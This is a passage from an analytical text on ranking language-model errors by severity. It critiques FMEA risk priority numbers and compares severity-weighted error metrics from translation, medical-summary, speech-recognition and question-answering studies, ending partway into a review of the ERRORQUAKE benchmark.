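The sums give the wrong ranking because the steps on the team's scales differ in size. Between the lowest and highest ratings in the example, one step multiplies the loss by about 2.7 on average, the number of errors by 2.1 and the chance of a miss by 1.5. A plain sum gives all three steps equal weight, so it ranks frequent errors that lawyers miss too high relative to severe ones. Weighting the scales by their average steps would overcorrect and rank fabrication first, because steps also vary in size within each scale.

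The team could instead build its ratings from doublings. In this table, the loss rating counts doublings above 1 unit of harm, the error rating counts doublings above 1 error per 10,000 answers, and the miss rating counts doublings above a 10% chance of going uncaught, all rounded to whole numbers:

| Failure mode | Loss | Errors | Misses | Sum | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconception echoing | 7 | 6 | 3 | 16 | 4,200 |
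| Document retrieval error | 4 | 8 | 2 | 14 | 2,400 |
| Fabrication | 10 | 4 | 0 | 14 | 2,000 |
| Recall error | 0 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 400 |

This ranking is right except that it ties two failures that do similar amounts of harm. But the team needs rough estimates of the losses and rates to produce it, so it is a simplified calculation of expected harm.

### Two hospital teams and one process

Better arithmetic can't rescue a ranking if another competent team would have given quite different ratings. In 2009, Shebl, Franklin and Barber had two teams carry out separate FMEAs of the same process: how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The 14 participants came from two large teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, reports the results:

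| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | About 50 | About 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Total RPN | 1,165 | 4,518 | |

The teams didn't agree on the five most important failures. Together they found about 83, so each missed about 40% of the combined list. If the teams had searched independently and every failure had been equally easy to find, the 17 that both found would suggest a total of nearly 150, including more than 60 that neither found. That estimate is very rough, partly because the teams may have described the same problem in different words.

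Multiplication probably exaggerated the difference in total RPN. The teams had about 50 failures each, with average RPNs of roughly 23 and 90. Typical ratings of about 3 in one team and 4.5 in the other would produce that fourfold gap.

Individual raters can also differ widely. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, one group's individual RPNs ranged from 1 to 320, but the highest average was 207. Many published FMEAs report only a consensus, which hides such differences. In the study of surface-guided radiotherapy, the two physicists who scored failures settled their differences in discussion with the team and didn't formally record them.

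Shebl and colleagues returned to the two antibiotic FMEAs in 2012 to check their accuracy. A researcher followed pharmacists on the wards for two weeks, spent two days in laboratories, and found that both teams had mapped the main steps correctly. The researchers then asked 56 other professionals to review the results, but only three replied. One pointed out missing failures, such as not checking for allergies, and thought some of the listed failures deserved a much higher priority.

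The most informative test used the trust's own incident reports. Of 52 reports about the two drugs over three years, 22 met the criteria for comparison. The teams had anticipated the type of failure in 13 of these. Seven of the other nine concerned omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. A team that lists a language model's errors could easily overlook omissions too.

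The evidence about the ratings themselves is weaker. The FMEA teams expected most failures to happen at least once a month, while the people who filed the reports mostly expected a similar incident about once a year. But Shebl and colleagues cite research finding that hospital reporting systems caught only about 6% of the adverse events in patients' records, so the teams' estimates may have been more accurate. The severity ratings aren't directly comparable either, because the reports recorded what had happened to a patient, while the teams had to imagine what might happen.

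Shebl and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the teams' ratings and those in the reports, giving coefficients of 0.42 for severity and 0.77 for probability. A correlation of 0.77 is strong and would normally be significant with 13 pairs, so either the test used fewer pairs or the figures are mislabelled. The lack of significance is therefore poor evidence that the probability ratings were wrong.

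Other studies suggest that the results depend on the method and the information available. *Investigation of Human Subjectivity during Failure Mode Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (Banghart, 2016) describes an experiment by Potts and colleagues in which groups of five beginners used either a healthcare version of FMEA or a structured "what if" discussion. Participants using FMEA found 72 risks and those using the discussion found 61, but more than half of the risks on each list were missing from the other.

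In his own experiment, Banghart asked people to rate the severity of aircraft failures. They gave less cautious ratings when they had more information, whether or not it was relevant, and their experience made no difference. However, each level of information came with a different aircraft system, so differences between the systems may explain part of the effect.

### The case for keeping the method

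Many defenders of FMEA accept that the RPN is crude and value the list of failures more than the score. William Levinson, replying to Wheeler's column, called the RPN "an aid to engineering judgment and not a substitute for it". Wheeler accepts that an FMEA before production, when there are no data, "beats the alternative of doing nothing". Shebl and colleagues see clear benefits in having people from several professions discuss a process, but no need to turn possible failures into numbers.

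A recent test in a Finnish children's hospital supports this view. Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, helped small teams assess processes such as introducing a new patient record system. Staff proposed 19 topics and completed 8. They dropped seven for lack of time and three because the person in charge thought an FMEA unnecessary, and one unit couldn't find a suitable process. The completed assessments identified 59 failures, and the teams planned 52 corrective actions. With so few failures, the teams could deal with nearly all of them and had little need to rank them by RPN.

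Each assessment also took only about 6 to 18 hours of staff time. Westgard quotes an estimate by Franklin, Shebl and Barber that a typical healthcare FMEA takes 96 hours: eight people in eight meetings of an hour and a half. But the Finnish study had no control group, and its first author worked in the department and led every meeting. It doesn't show that FMEA made patients safer. Färlin-Helin and colleagues note that FMEA studies seldom report a reduction in failures.

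Another reader of Wheeler's column, Christopher Vallee, argued that people once had to agree on the length of an inch too, so FMEA ratings can work if everyone applies them consistently. Consistency would help two teams reach the same answer, but it would not make a severity of 8 twice as bad as a 4, whereas two inches are twice as long as one whatever length people choose for an inch.

Another defense of the RPN, that a rough ranking is better than none, holds in the worked example only for some uses of the ranking. The RPN puts five of the six pairs of failures in the same order as expected harm does, whereas guessing would get three right on average. But making the four repairs in RPN order would avoid 21,200 units of harm in 18 weeks, less than the average of 28,750 across all 24 possible orders. Making them in order of expected harm would avoid 29,000, barely above that average.

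The example is invented, so it shows only that an RPN ranking can do worse than chance. Krisper cites work by Cox which found that risk tables can also do worse than chance when their factors are negatively correlated, so that the worst failures tend to be the rarest. Language model failures may well follow this pattern. The four in the example do, since their order by severity is the reverse of their order by frequency.

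Emert and colleagues offer the most careful defence. They concede that the RPN isn't reliable for ranking individual failures and base their conclusions on changes in the total score for the whole process. They describe their method as "algebraically rigorous but measurement-theoretically conditional".

This narrower use avoids arguments about cut-offs, but recoding can still change the result. Suppose one repair to the legal research tool lowers the occurrence rating of recall error from 9 to 5, and another lowers the detection rating of fabrication from 3 to 2. With the original ratings, the total RPN falls by 8.7% after the recall repair and 5.6% after the fabrication repair. With severity recoded as 1, 3, 6 and 10, the reductions are 5.1% and 7.3%, so the fabrication repair looks better. A change of scale is less likely to reverse a wide gap, such as the one between log-file checks and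 independent recalculation in the proton therapy study, than a narrow one, such as that study's gap between log-file checks and physical measurements.

### Replacements for the RPN

Wheeler suggests writing the three ratings side by side as a code, with severity first, then occurrence, then detection. The legal research tool's failures would be 943 (fabrication), 658 (misconception echoing), 476 (document retrieval error) and 297 (recall error). Different sets of ratings can't tie, and recoding a scale can't change the order as long as each rating stays a single digit. Wheeler prefers five levels per scale, which gives 125 codes, one for each combination. The code is a form of strict severity-first ordering, so it has the same drawback. As one reader pointed out, 811 outranks 799, although the second failure is almost as severe, far more common and much harder to catch.

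Franceschini and Galetto (2001), in *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, also avoid arithmetic on the ratings. If all three scales are equally important, each failure's priority is its lowest rating, so a failure ranks high only if all three ratings are high. For the legal research tool, the priorities are 5 for misconception echoing, 4 for document retrieval error, 3 for fabrication and 2 for recall error, the same order as expected harm.

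That match is partly luck. The method compares a severity rating with a detection rating, so it assumes a given level means the same degree of danger on every scale. If severity were recoded as 1, 3, 6 and 10, document retrieval error would drop to 3 and tie with fabrication. A fatal failure with an occurrence rating of 1 would get the lowest possible priority, even if nobody could detect it.

Franceschini and Galetto also let a team make some scales more important than others. Each scale gets a minimum level based on its importance, low for important scales and high for unimportant ones. The team raises any rating below its scale's minimum to that minimum, then picks the lowest of the three ratings, so a low rating on an unimportant scale can't give a failure a low priority. In their example of a car's cooling fan, each of four faults ranks as the most urgent under at least one choice of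 importance for the scales.

Action priority avoids multiplication but produces many ties and sudden jumps between levels. Tables can also rank risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats an example from Cox that uses an earlier version of the US military's table. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. The table rates the first leak Medium and the second High, although the first loses 52.5 pounds a week.

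Like Kmenta and Ishii, Flaig would use costs and probabilities, but he then divides the result by 11 minus the detection rating. A new check that lowered this rating from 10 to 9 would halve the estimated risk, regardless of what share of failures it caught.

| Method | Order for the legal research tool | Effect of recoding one scale | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPN | Misconception, document retrieval, recall, fabrication | Can change the order | Treats ratings as amounts |
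| Wheeler's code | Fabrication, misconception, document retrieval, recall | None | Severity outweighs everything else |
| Lowest rating | Misconception, document retrieval, fabrication, recall | Can change the order | Ignores rare catastrophes |
| Action priority | Fabrication, then the other three tied | None if the table changes to match | Few levels and sudden jumps |
| Sum of doublings | Misconception, then fabrication and document retrieval tied, then recall | Not allowed, since each step has a fixed meaning | Needs estimates of loss |

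None of these methods would have helped the hospital teams notice omitted doses or made them agree on their ratings. For a short list of failures, a team could reasonably discuss the three ratings without combining them. If the team needs a single ranking, doublings are the best of these options, because other people can check each rating against data.

### A test for language models

Developers could settle much of this argument by having several teams analyse the same model independently. Each team would get the same product description and rating scale, and submit its list and ratings before launch. Five teams would give ten pairs to compare, while the antibiotic study had only one. If the teams' lists differed as much as the hospital teams' lists did, a developer would gain more from combining several lists than from refining the scores on one.

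The developer would then compare the rankings with the harm that errors caused after launch. Errors should be easier to count for a language model than for a hospital, because the software can record every answer. Legal experts could look for errors in those records with the same mix of random samples and targeted searches as in error analysis. Losses would be harder to measure, since someone would have to ask the lawyers what happened after they relied on a wrong answer.

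Repairs would complicate the comparison. If a team correctly predicted that misconception echoing would do the most harm, and the developer then fixed it, later incidents would make the prediction look wrong. The developer could avoid this by also running the unrepaired model on the same questions, without showing its answers to anyone.

The test should also include simpler rankings, such as ordering failures by how often they occurred in a pilot, or having an experienced lawyer order them without numbers. If the RPN predicted harm no better than the lawyer's ranking, teams could keep the list of failures and stop multiplying the ratings.

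## Severity-weighted error scores in translation, medicine and speech

Researchers who study machine translation, medical summaries and speech recognition usually start from errors a system has already made, whereas an FMEA team rates failures it expects. The researchers mark each error in a sample of outputs, assign it to a severity class and give it that class's weight. Then they add up the weights and divide by the number of words or answers, so that samples of different sizes can be compared. The result is a severity-weighted metric, an error score in which worse errors count for more.

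### The scoring scheme for translation

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a framework for grading translation errors, developed in European research projects between 2012 and 2018. Freitag, Foster and colleagues adapted it to machine translation at Google in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). Professional translators marked up to five errors in each segment of translated news, usually about a sentence long. A minor error, such as an awkward phrase, added 1 point to the error score. A major error, meaning a real mistake in translation or grammar, added 5. A minor punctuation error added 0.1, and a segment too garbled to mark added 25.

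Suppose a German leaflet tells patients to take one tablet twice a day with food and not to drive. Two programs translate it into English:

- Program A: "Take one tablets two times at day with food. Do not to drive."
- Program B: "Take one tablet twice a day with food. You may drive."

Program A makes four minor errors and program B makes one major error, so B ranks higher by error count. If a minor error loses 1 point and a major error loses 5, A loses 4 points and B loses 5, which reverses the order. The order reverses when the weight of a major error, relative to a minor one, exceeds A's extra minor errors divided by B's extra major errors, which is 4 here. A program with fewer errors of both kinds ranks higher whatever the weights.

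The last step is to adjust for length. *LQM* (2026), a recent translation metric with weights of 1, 5 and 25 for minor, major and critical errors, uses this formula:

Score = 100 × (1 − penalty points ÷ words in the translation), with a minimum of 0

Program A's 13-word translation scores 69 and program B's 11-word translation scores 55. Dividing by the translation's own length rewards padding. If program B added nine useless words and an annotator marked them as one more minor error, its score would rise to 70, above A's.

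The same weights can be used to rank types of error. In the English–German texts that Freitag's translators marked, mistranslation ranked first both by number of errors and by share of the machine translations' penalty points. Punctuation was the second most common problem, with 20.3% of all errors, but it accounted for only 1.6% of those points. Garbled segments made up 0.2% of errors but 3.4% of the points.

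Freitag and colleagues gave punctuation its low weight partly because software can easily correct it. That makes sense for comparing translation systems. A team deciding what to repair should keep ease of repair out of the severity weight, because an easy repair is a reason to fix an error sooner.

Translators also mark omissions and additions, and an addition is the closest translation error to fabrication. Omissions were twice as common as additions in the English–German texts and nearly ten times as common in the Chinese–English ones. They were also more often major. In English–German, 13.4% of omissions were major, compared with 6.7% of additions, and in Chinese–English the figures were 61.3% and 40.2%. Omission therefore ranks above addition in translation by frequency, severity and total points.

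### Omissions and inventions in medical summaries

Medical studies give a less consistent answer, partly because they define and count errors differently.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, examined 450 notes on mock primary care consultations. The notes came from 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, which mostly compared ways of instructing GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. A hallucination was a sentence in the note that the transcript didn't support, and an omission was a relevant sentence in the transcript that the note left out. Either error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. All the researchers worked for Tortus, a company whose product writes such notes.

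The doctors found that 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences contained hallucinations and that the notes omitted 3.45% of 49,590 transcript sentences. The average note had 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions, so omissions were about nine times as common. The percentages differ by a factor of only a little over two because they have different denominators.

Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, tested commercial products. They played recordings of eight consultations, performed by actors, to seven AI scribes, which are programs that listen to a consultation and write the note. Four doctors rated each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal), and the researchers averaged the ratings to get a weight, w. They then calculated two versions of what they call an Impact Score:

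Linear score = w

Exponential score = e^w − e

Under the linear score, five irrelevant errors count as much as one fatal error. The exponential score gives an irrelevant error 0, a negligible one 4.67 and a fatal one 146, so a fatal error counts as much as about 31 negligible ones. Averaging the doctors' ratings before applying the exponential gives a lower score when they disagree. If two doctors rate an error 3 and two rate it 5, the average rating of 4 gives an exponential score of 51.9, whereas the average of their separate scores would be 81.5.

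In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 summarised doctors' notes on 100 real, randomly chosen visits to a San Francisco emergency department. Two junior doctors looked for errors in each summary, and one senior physician scored each error's potential harm from 0 (none) to 7 (death).

The studies' main results for the two kinds of error are:

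| Measure | Asgari and colleagues | Draper and colleagues | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of hallucinations | 191 | 7.8% of errors | In 42% of summaries |
| Frequency of omissions | 1,712 | 83.8% of errors | In 47% of summaries |
| Severity of hallucinations | 44% major | 18.8% rated 4 or more | Average harm 0.42 |
| Severity of omissions | 16.7% major | 5.3% rated 4 or more | Average harm 0.67 |
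| Severe hallucinations | 84 | About 20% of severe errors | 1 |
| Severe omissions | 286 | 60% of severe errors | 2 |

"Severe" means major in the first study and a rating of at least 4 in the other two. Those two also had a separate category for details that contradicted the source. Asgari and colleagues counted many of these contradictions as hallucinations, and only 82 of their 191 hallucinations were fabrications in the narrow sense of invented information.

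Omissions were more common than hallucinations in all three studies. In the first two, a hallucination was more likely to be severe than an omission, but in the emergency department study omissions were worse on average. A team that ranks errors by typical severity would therefore fix hallucinations first based on the primary care evidence, and omissions first based on the emergency department evidence.

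The San Francisco result may be an artefact, because the hospital had removed identifying details from the notes and 15 of the 48 hallucinations were GPT-4 filling in the resulting blanks. Such blanks don't occur in ordinary use. They may have lowered the average score by adding harmless inventions, but they also led to the worst error in the study, which the physician scored 6. GPT-4 filled a blank with a diagnosis of vertigo, probably caused by a stroke, for a patient who had a migraine. The two severe omissions, a stroke alert and a measurement of eye pressure, each scored 4.

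The order of these three errors depends on how far apart the steps of the scale are. If a team adds the scores, the two omissions total 8 and the hallucination 6. If each step doubles the harm, the hallucination counts for 64 and the two omissions together for 32.

In the study by Asgari and colleagues, by contrast, omissions do more total harm across all 450 notes whatever weight major errors are given, because omissions outnumbered hallucinations among both major and minor errors. Hallucinations could come first only if a major hallucination did more than 3.4 times as much harm as a major omission. The result is similar for the AI scribes. Omissions were about three times as common as hallucinations among severe errors, and a rating of 5 adds only 2.8 times as many exponential points as a 4, so severe omissions would have the higher total even if the doctors had rated every severe hallucination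 5 and every severe omission 4.

The prompt can change this order. One of Asgari's two best prompts produced 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions in 25 notes. The other produced 2 major hallucinations, 1 minor hallucination, 54 minor omissions and no major omissions. If a major error counted five times as much as a minor one, the second prompt's omissions would score 54 points and its hallucinations 11, but hallucinations would score higher if a major error counted more than 26.5 times as much. A company should therefore rank errors from the current version of its own product, since a published ranking may describe a prompt it doesn't use.

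Users' comments also point to omissions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians in San Diego tried a tool that summarises patients' past notes and commented on 147 summaries. They mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinated or wrong information 5 times. Kahl and colleagues conclude that omissions may be the larger threat to the accuracy and usefulness of such tools. But nobody graded the errors by severity, and one of the five was serious. A cardiology note described a narrowed heart valve as severe, and the summary called it moderate. The tool also ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle only a few thousand words at once, which probably caused some of the omissions. Newer models can take in far more text.

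Error rates from different medical studies are hard to compare, even for the same kind of error. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies in which hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of this spread probably arises because studies count hallucinations in different units. Asgari and colleagues found them in 1.47% of sentences, and Williams and colleagues found them in 42% of summaries, but these results work out to similar rates per document, 0.42 and 0.48 hallucinations respectively. Both teams used GPT-4 versions from June 2023.

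### Similar error rates, different severity in speech recognition

Speech recognition programs sometimes write words that nobody spoke. For *HALAS* (2026), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues had annotators listen to 3,611 clips from companies' earnings calls and mark such words in the output of seven programs. They picked clips on which the programs disagreed, so the error rates are much higher than in everyday use.

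Two programs from Nvidia, Parakeet and Canary, hallucinated in nearly the same share of clips, 33.7% and 33.6%. But more than 38% of Canary's hallucinations severely distorted the meaning, while more than 25% of Parakeet's did. A smaller version of Canary hallucinated in only 30.4% of clips, but more than 38% of its hallucinations were also severe. It would rank ahead of Parakeet if all hallucinations were counted equally, but probably behind it if only severe ones were counted.

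The difference seems to come from which words the programs hallucinate. Ten stock phrases made up 83% of Parakeet's hallucinations but only 44% of Canary's. Across all seven programs, the most common hallucinations were words such as "you", "thank you" and "okay", which are harmless in most business calls. But a hallucinated "yes" could be dangerous in a medical transcript, for example after a question about whether the patient has stopped taking a drug, so the severity shares may not carry over to other uses.

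They also depend on an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted the hallucinations into minor, moderate and severe. It graded each one five times and mostly gave the same grade, which shows that its grades are consistent but not that they are accurate. Barański and colleagues also tested how well the same model could find hallucinations in one program's output when given the correct transcript. Only 30% of the outputs it flagged contained a hallucination, and it missed 37% of the outputs that had one. Grading errors that people have already marked is easier than finding them, but these results are still a good reason to have people check a sample of the grades.

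### Harm to the reader and confidence in a false claim

In the medical studies, severity means the possible consequence for a patient. The translation and speech scores measure how much an error changes the meaning, as a substitute for its consequences. Some research on models that answer questions about images uses "severity" to mean how confidently a model makes a false claim.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Tone Matters*, showed three such models 600 artificial images in which the requested detail was missing or unreadable, such as an access card with blurred text. GPT-4o mini then scored each answer's severity from 1 to 5, based on how confident and specific its unsupported content was. It did this without seeing the images, which was possible because any specific answer had to be invented.

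A larger version of the experiment by Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, covered nine models and 800 images. It measured separately how often a model invented an answer and how confident and specific those answers were. The two measures didn't always rise and fall together, so neither can replace the other.

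Neither measures harm. A precise, confident error about the colour of someone's shirt would score higher than a hesitant misreading of the dose on a medicine bottle, although the misreading could poison the person who asked.

Jiang and colleagues argue that a hedged guess and a detailed false claim carry very different practical risks. They are right, mainly because the two differ in how likely the reader is to believe them. In the expected harm formula, that likelihood belongs in the chance that the error goes uncaught, so a team that also counted confidence towards severity would count it twice. Specific claims can also be easier to catch, since a lawyer can look up an exact case name but not a vague reference to "several decisions".

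Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, offer a way to keep the two apart. They score how badly each answer hallucinates and separately give each question a risk level, r, from 1 to 5, for its possible impact in the real world. The combined score is

(sum of r × hallucination score) ÷ (sum of r)

Suppose a test has one question about a medicine bottle, with a risk of 5, and one about a shirt, with a risk of 1. A model that invents only the dose scores 5/6, or 0.83, and a model that invents only the colour scores 0.17. Without risk levels, both would score 0.5. The weighting is a clear improvement, although a maximum ratio of 5 to 1 understates the difference between a poisoning and a wrong colour. The risk level is also set per question, not per answer, so a slightly wrong dose and a tenfold overdose carry the same risk.

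### Who chose the weights

Freitag and colleagues gave minor errors a weight of 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors. They chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking of translation systems with a clear separation between them. Those properties are useful in a contest, but they are not evidence that a major error does five times as much damage as a minor one.

They also dropped the "critical" class that many versions of MQM include, because its definition often depends on context and annotators would probably disagree about it. A company that knows how people will use its product has that context, so it has less reason to leave the class out.

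Schemes that include a critical class weight it very differently:

- *Preliminary Stage*, part of a guide to MQM, sets defaults of 1, 5 and 25 for its three classes of actual error.
- The European Parliament multiplies minor, major and critical errors in its translations by 50, 150 and 1,500, a ratio of 1 to 3 to 30.
- *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) uses 1, 5 and 10 and attributes these weights to MQM.

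If a major error were worth 3 points, program B's translation of the leaflet would again beat program A's, losing 3 points to A's 4. But telling patients that they may drive arguably makes the leaflet unfit for use, which is how the Parliament defines a critical error. Program B would then lose 30 points. How the error is classified matters more here than whether a major error is worth 3 points or 5.

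Some scores add up the severity level numbers instead of giving each level a weight. The guidelines for WMT, an annual machine translation competition, have four severity levels, from a slight change of wording to a substantial distortion. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic scorer that uses these levels as points, so a translation with errors at levels 2, 1 and 3 loses 6 points. Four changes of wording that affect neither clarity nor intent therefore lose as many points as one error that makes the translation unfaithful. As with the RPN, the mistake is to treat ordinal ratings as amounts.

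### Whether other weights change the result

Large differences between systems usually remain when the weights change. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026) compared five AI interpreters with 26 human performances on four English–Chinese texts. The main analysis counted a major error as five minor ones, and repeat analyses used ratios of 3 to 1 and 10 to 1 or counted only major errors. On the first text, system B beat 21 or 22 of the human performances under every weighting. System D never beat any human on any text.

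The results of closer comparisons depended more on the weights. On the second text, system E beat 17 of the 26 human interpreters with weights of 3 to 1, 16 at 5 to 1, 11 at 10 to 1 and 10 when only major errors counted. The choice of weights therefore determined whether it beat most of them or lost to most of them. Changing the weights never reversed the order of two AI systems on any text, though some moved into or out of a tie.

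The 2024 translation study found much less stability. It compared four sets of weights for scoring how well translations of user-generated text, such as social media posts, preserve emotion. It measured stability as a correlation between rankings, where 1 means an identical order. The study chose weights of 1, 5 and 10 because they had the highest correlation, but this was only 0.27. The other three sets were near 0.05.

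The choice of annotators can affect scores as much as the choice of weights. The strictest of Freitag's six Chinese–English translators gave 79% more penalty points than the most lenient, although all six rated similar amounts of output from every system. A team that changes annotators between two versions of a product could mistake a difference in strictness for a change in quality.

### Whether anyone has compared the weights with harm

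In translation, the closest thing to a check on severity weights is a comparison with people's overall scores for a text. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), the overall score had a correlation of −0.52 with the number of major errors, −0.45 with missing content and −0.20 with minor errors. These results support giving major errors and omissions more weight than minor errors, but they can't show how much more. They also reflect readers' opinions of a translation rather than the damage it does.

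The medical studies asked doctors to estimate how errors might affect patients. Asgari and colleagues asked whether an error could change a patient's care, Draper and colleagues asked how relevant it was to that care, and Williams and colleagues asked what harm it might cause. None of the studies tracked what happened to patients, which would have been impossible with actors and mock consultations. Draper and colleagues point out that their Impact Score has no validated threshold for an acceptable note, and that a full risk assessment would also need the probability of each error. Doctors are also supposed to review such notes before filing them, so some of the errors would never affect a patient.

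Researchers in this area rarely assess even hypothetical harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients from a model's errors.

The imaginary legal research tool shows what can happen when nobody compares the weights with losses. Suppose the team classes recall errors as minor, document retrieval errors and echoed misconceptions as major, and fabrications as critical, with weights of 1, 5 and 25:

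| Failure mode | Errors per 10,000 answers | Weight | Weighted score | Score with average loss as the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document retrieval error | 300 | 5 | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Recall error | 800 | 1 | 800 | 800 |
| Fabrication | 20 | 25 | 500 | 20,000 |
| Misconception echoing | 60 | 5 | 300 | 6,000 |

The severity-weighted score ranks fabrication third, behind recall errors that waste a few minutes each. If each type of error is weighted by its average loss instead, fabrication ranks first by a wide margin. Fabrication would need a weight above 75 to rank first in the severity-weighted score, but the translation schemes weight a critical error at most 30 times as heavily as a minor one.

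The last column still assumes that lawyers miss every error. Misconception echoing ranks first by expected harm, which accounts for the errors lawyers catch.

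## Error severity in general question answering, and how reliably it is judged

Scores for translations and medical notes depend on someone separating minor errors from major ones. This is harder to do for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject, because nobody knows what the reader will do with the answer. Wang tried to grade severity across many subjects with ERRORQUAKE, a benchmark released in June 2026. The results suggest that models with similar error rates can make errors of quite different severity, but the benchmark's main statistic is a poor basis for ranking the models.

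### A scale from 0 to 4

A language model wrote the benchmark's 10,000 questions, which cover eight subject areas, including law, finance and history, at five levels of difficulty. Wang put them to 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each answer got a severity score from 0 to 4 in steps of half a point. These are the main levels:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct and complete | |
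| 1 | A detail is wrong, but the answer is essentially right | Wrong middle name |
| 2 | A significant error that most readers would believe | An important event placed in the wrong year |
| 3 | The answer is built around a wrong claim | Wrong law cited |
| 3.5 | A limited invention, stated confidently | |
| 4 | Much of the answer is invented | A court case that doesn't exist |

Two LLM judges scored each answer against a reference answer, and the software averaged their scores. If the scores were more than a point apart, a third judge scored the answer and the software took the median. Three people also rated a sample of 519 items.

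The benchmark doesn't cover proprietary models, so it doesn't measure how severe the strongest current models' errors are. The largest conventional model in the main analysis has 36 billion parameters. The questions were also hard for these models, which got between 50% and 66% of them at least slightly wrong.

Wang is the only author, and the June deposit contains the paper but no data for others to check. The reference list has at least one clear mistake. It describes *DAHL* as a study of legal errors and credits it to the wrong people, but *DAHL* is a study by Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024) that tested answers to biomedical questions. This mistake is a reason to want someone else to repeat Wang's measurements, though it doesn't invalidate them.

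### The tail slope

Wang borrowed the main statistic from the study of earthquakes. Small earthquakes far outnumber large ones, and the Gutenberg–Richter law describes how quickly the numbers fall as magnitude rises. For a model's errors, let N(m) be the number with a severity of at least m. The law then becomes

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

where a depends on how many errors there are and b, the tail slope, on how fast they become rarer. If b is 1, each extra point of severity cuts the number of errors to a tenth. If b is 0.6, it cuts the number only to a quarter. A low b therefore means that severe errors make up a larger share of the errors the formula covers.

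To estimate b, the analyst chooses a cut-off, averages the severity of all errors at or above it, and calculates

b = 0.434 ÷ (average severity − cut-off + 0.25)

The 0.434 converts natural logarithms to base 10, and the 0.25 is half a step on the scale. With a cut-off of 2.5, if the errors above it have an average severity of 2.7, b is 0.434 ÷ 0.45, or 0.96. If they average 3.0, b is 0.58.

In 85 of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 models, the two models had error rates within 5 percentage points of each other, but the 95% confidence intervals for their slopes didn't overlap. Wang concludes that an error rate alone hides differences in severity. That count uses what the paper calls human-consensus scores. With the LLM judges' scores, it falls to 31.

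### Two models with equally many severe errors

The paper's leading example is a pair of models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B. Both got about 59% of questions wrong, and their slopes differ by 0.47. That difference matches an earlier run on 4,000 questions, scored by LLM judges, in which DeepSeek-V3.2 had a slope of 0.655 and Ministral-14B one of 1.122. DeepSeek-V3.2 should therefore be the model with relatively more severe errors. The same run gives these error rates:

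| Severity of at least | DeepSeek-V3.2, errors per million questions | Ministral-14B, errors per million questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 150,125 | 208,218 |
| 2.0 | 69,424 | 99,975 |
| 2.5 | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3.0 | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 | 501 | 752 |
| 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

At thresholds of 3.0 and above, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B perform almost identically, and at lower thresholds DeepSeek-V3.2 does better. A company that chose Ministral-14B for its steeper slope would get no fewer severe errors and many more moderate ones.

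The slope is misleading here partly because the method chooses a separate cut-off for each model. On the full 10,000 questions, it used all 5,548 of DeepSeek-V3.2's errors but only the worst 231 of Ministral-14B's, so the two slopes describe different parts of the scale. When Wang included all of Ministral-14B's errors in the earlier run, that model's slope dropped to 0.534, lower than DeepSeek-V3.2's in either run.

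Even with a shared cut-off, the formula for b would use the average severity of the errors and ignore how many there are. A model with 1,000 errors above the cut-off has the same slope as one with 100 if the averages are equal, although the first does about ten times as much harm.

Wang also tested whether the slope could predict how many errors of severity 3 or higher each model made. The target, set in advance, was a correlation of at least 0.75 between the predicted and actual rankings of the 21 models, but the result was 0.44. Only four predictions came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number, and the other 17 were too low.

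The paper's claim about model size is also fragile, because it depends on the cut-off. Among 14 conventional models, larger ones tended to have lower slopes, with a correlation of −0.56 on the LLM judges' scores. With a fixed cut-off of 1.5, the correlation became +0.84. Wang attributes the reversal to larger models making relatively fewer moderate errors but having a heavier tail of very severe ones. Even if this is right, larger models don't necessarily make a greater number of severe errors. The two models with the most errors at 3 or above, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, were among the smallest.

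Counting errors above a threshold is simpler than using the slope, measures what developers care about, and better supports the paper's central claim. After correction for multiple comparisons, 58 pairs with similar error rates differed significantly in how many errors scored 3 or more, and 76 in how many scored 2.5 or more.

Threshold counts give imprecise rates because severe errors are rare. A rate of 4,260 per million comes from about 17 answers out of 4,000, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2,500 to 6,800 per million. A team that needs a narrower range has to grade more answers or use a lower threshold.

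### Which kinds of error score highest

Three experts sorted the errors in the human-rated sample into six categories and agreed closely on where they belonged:

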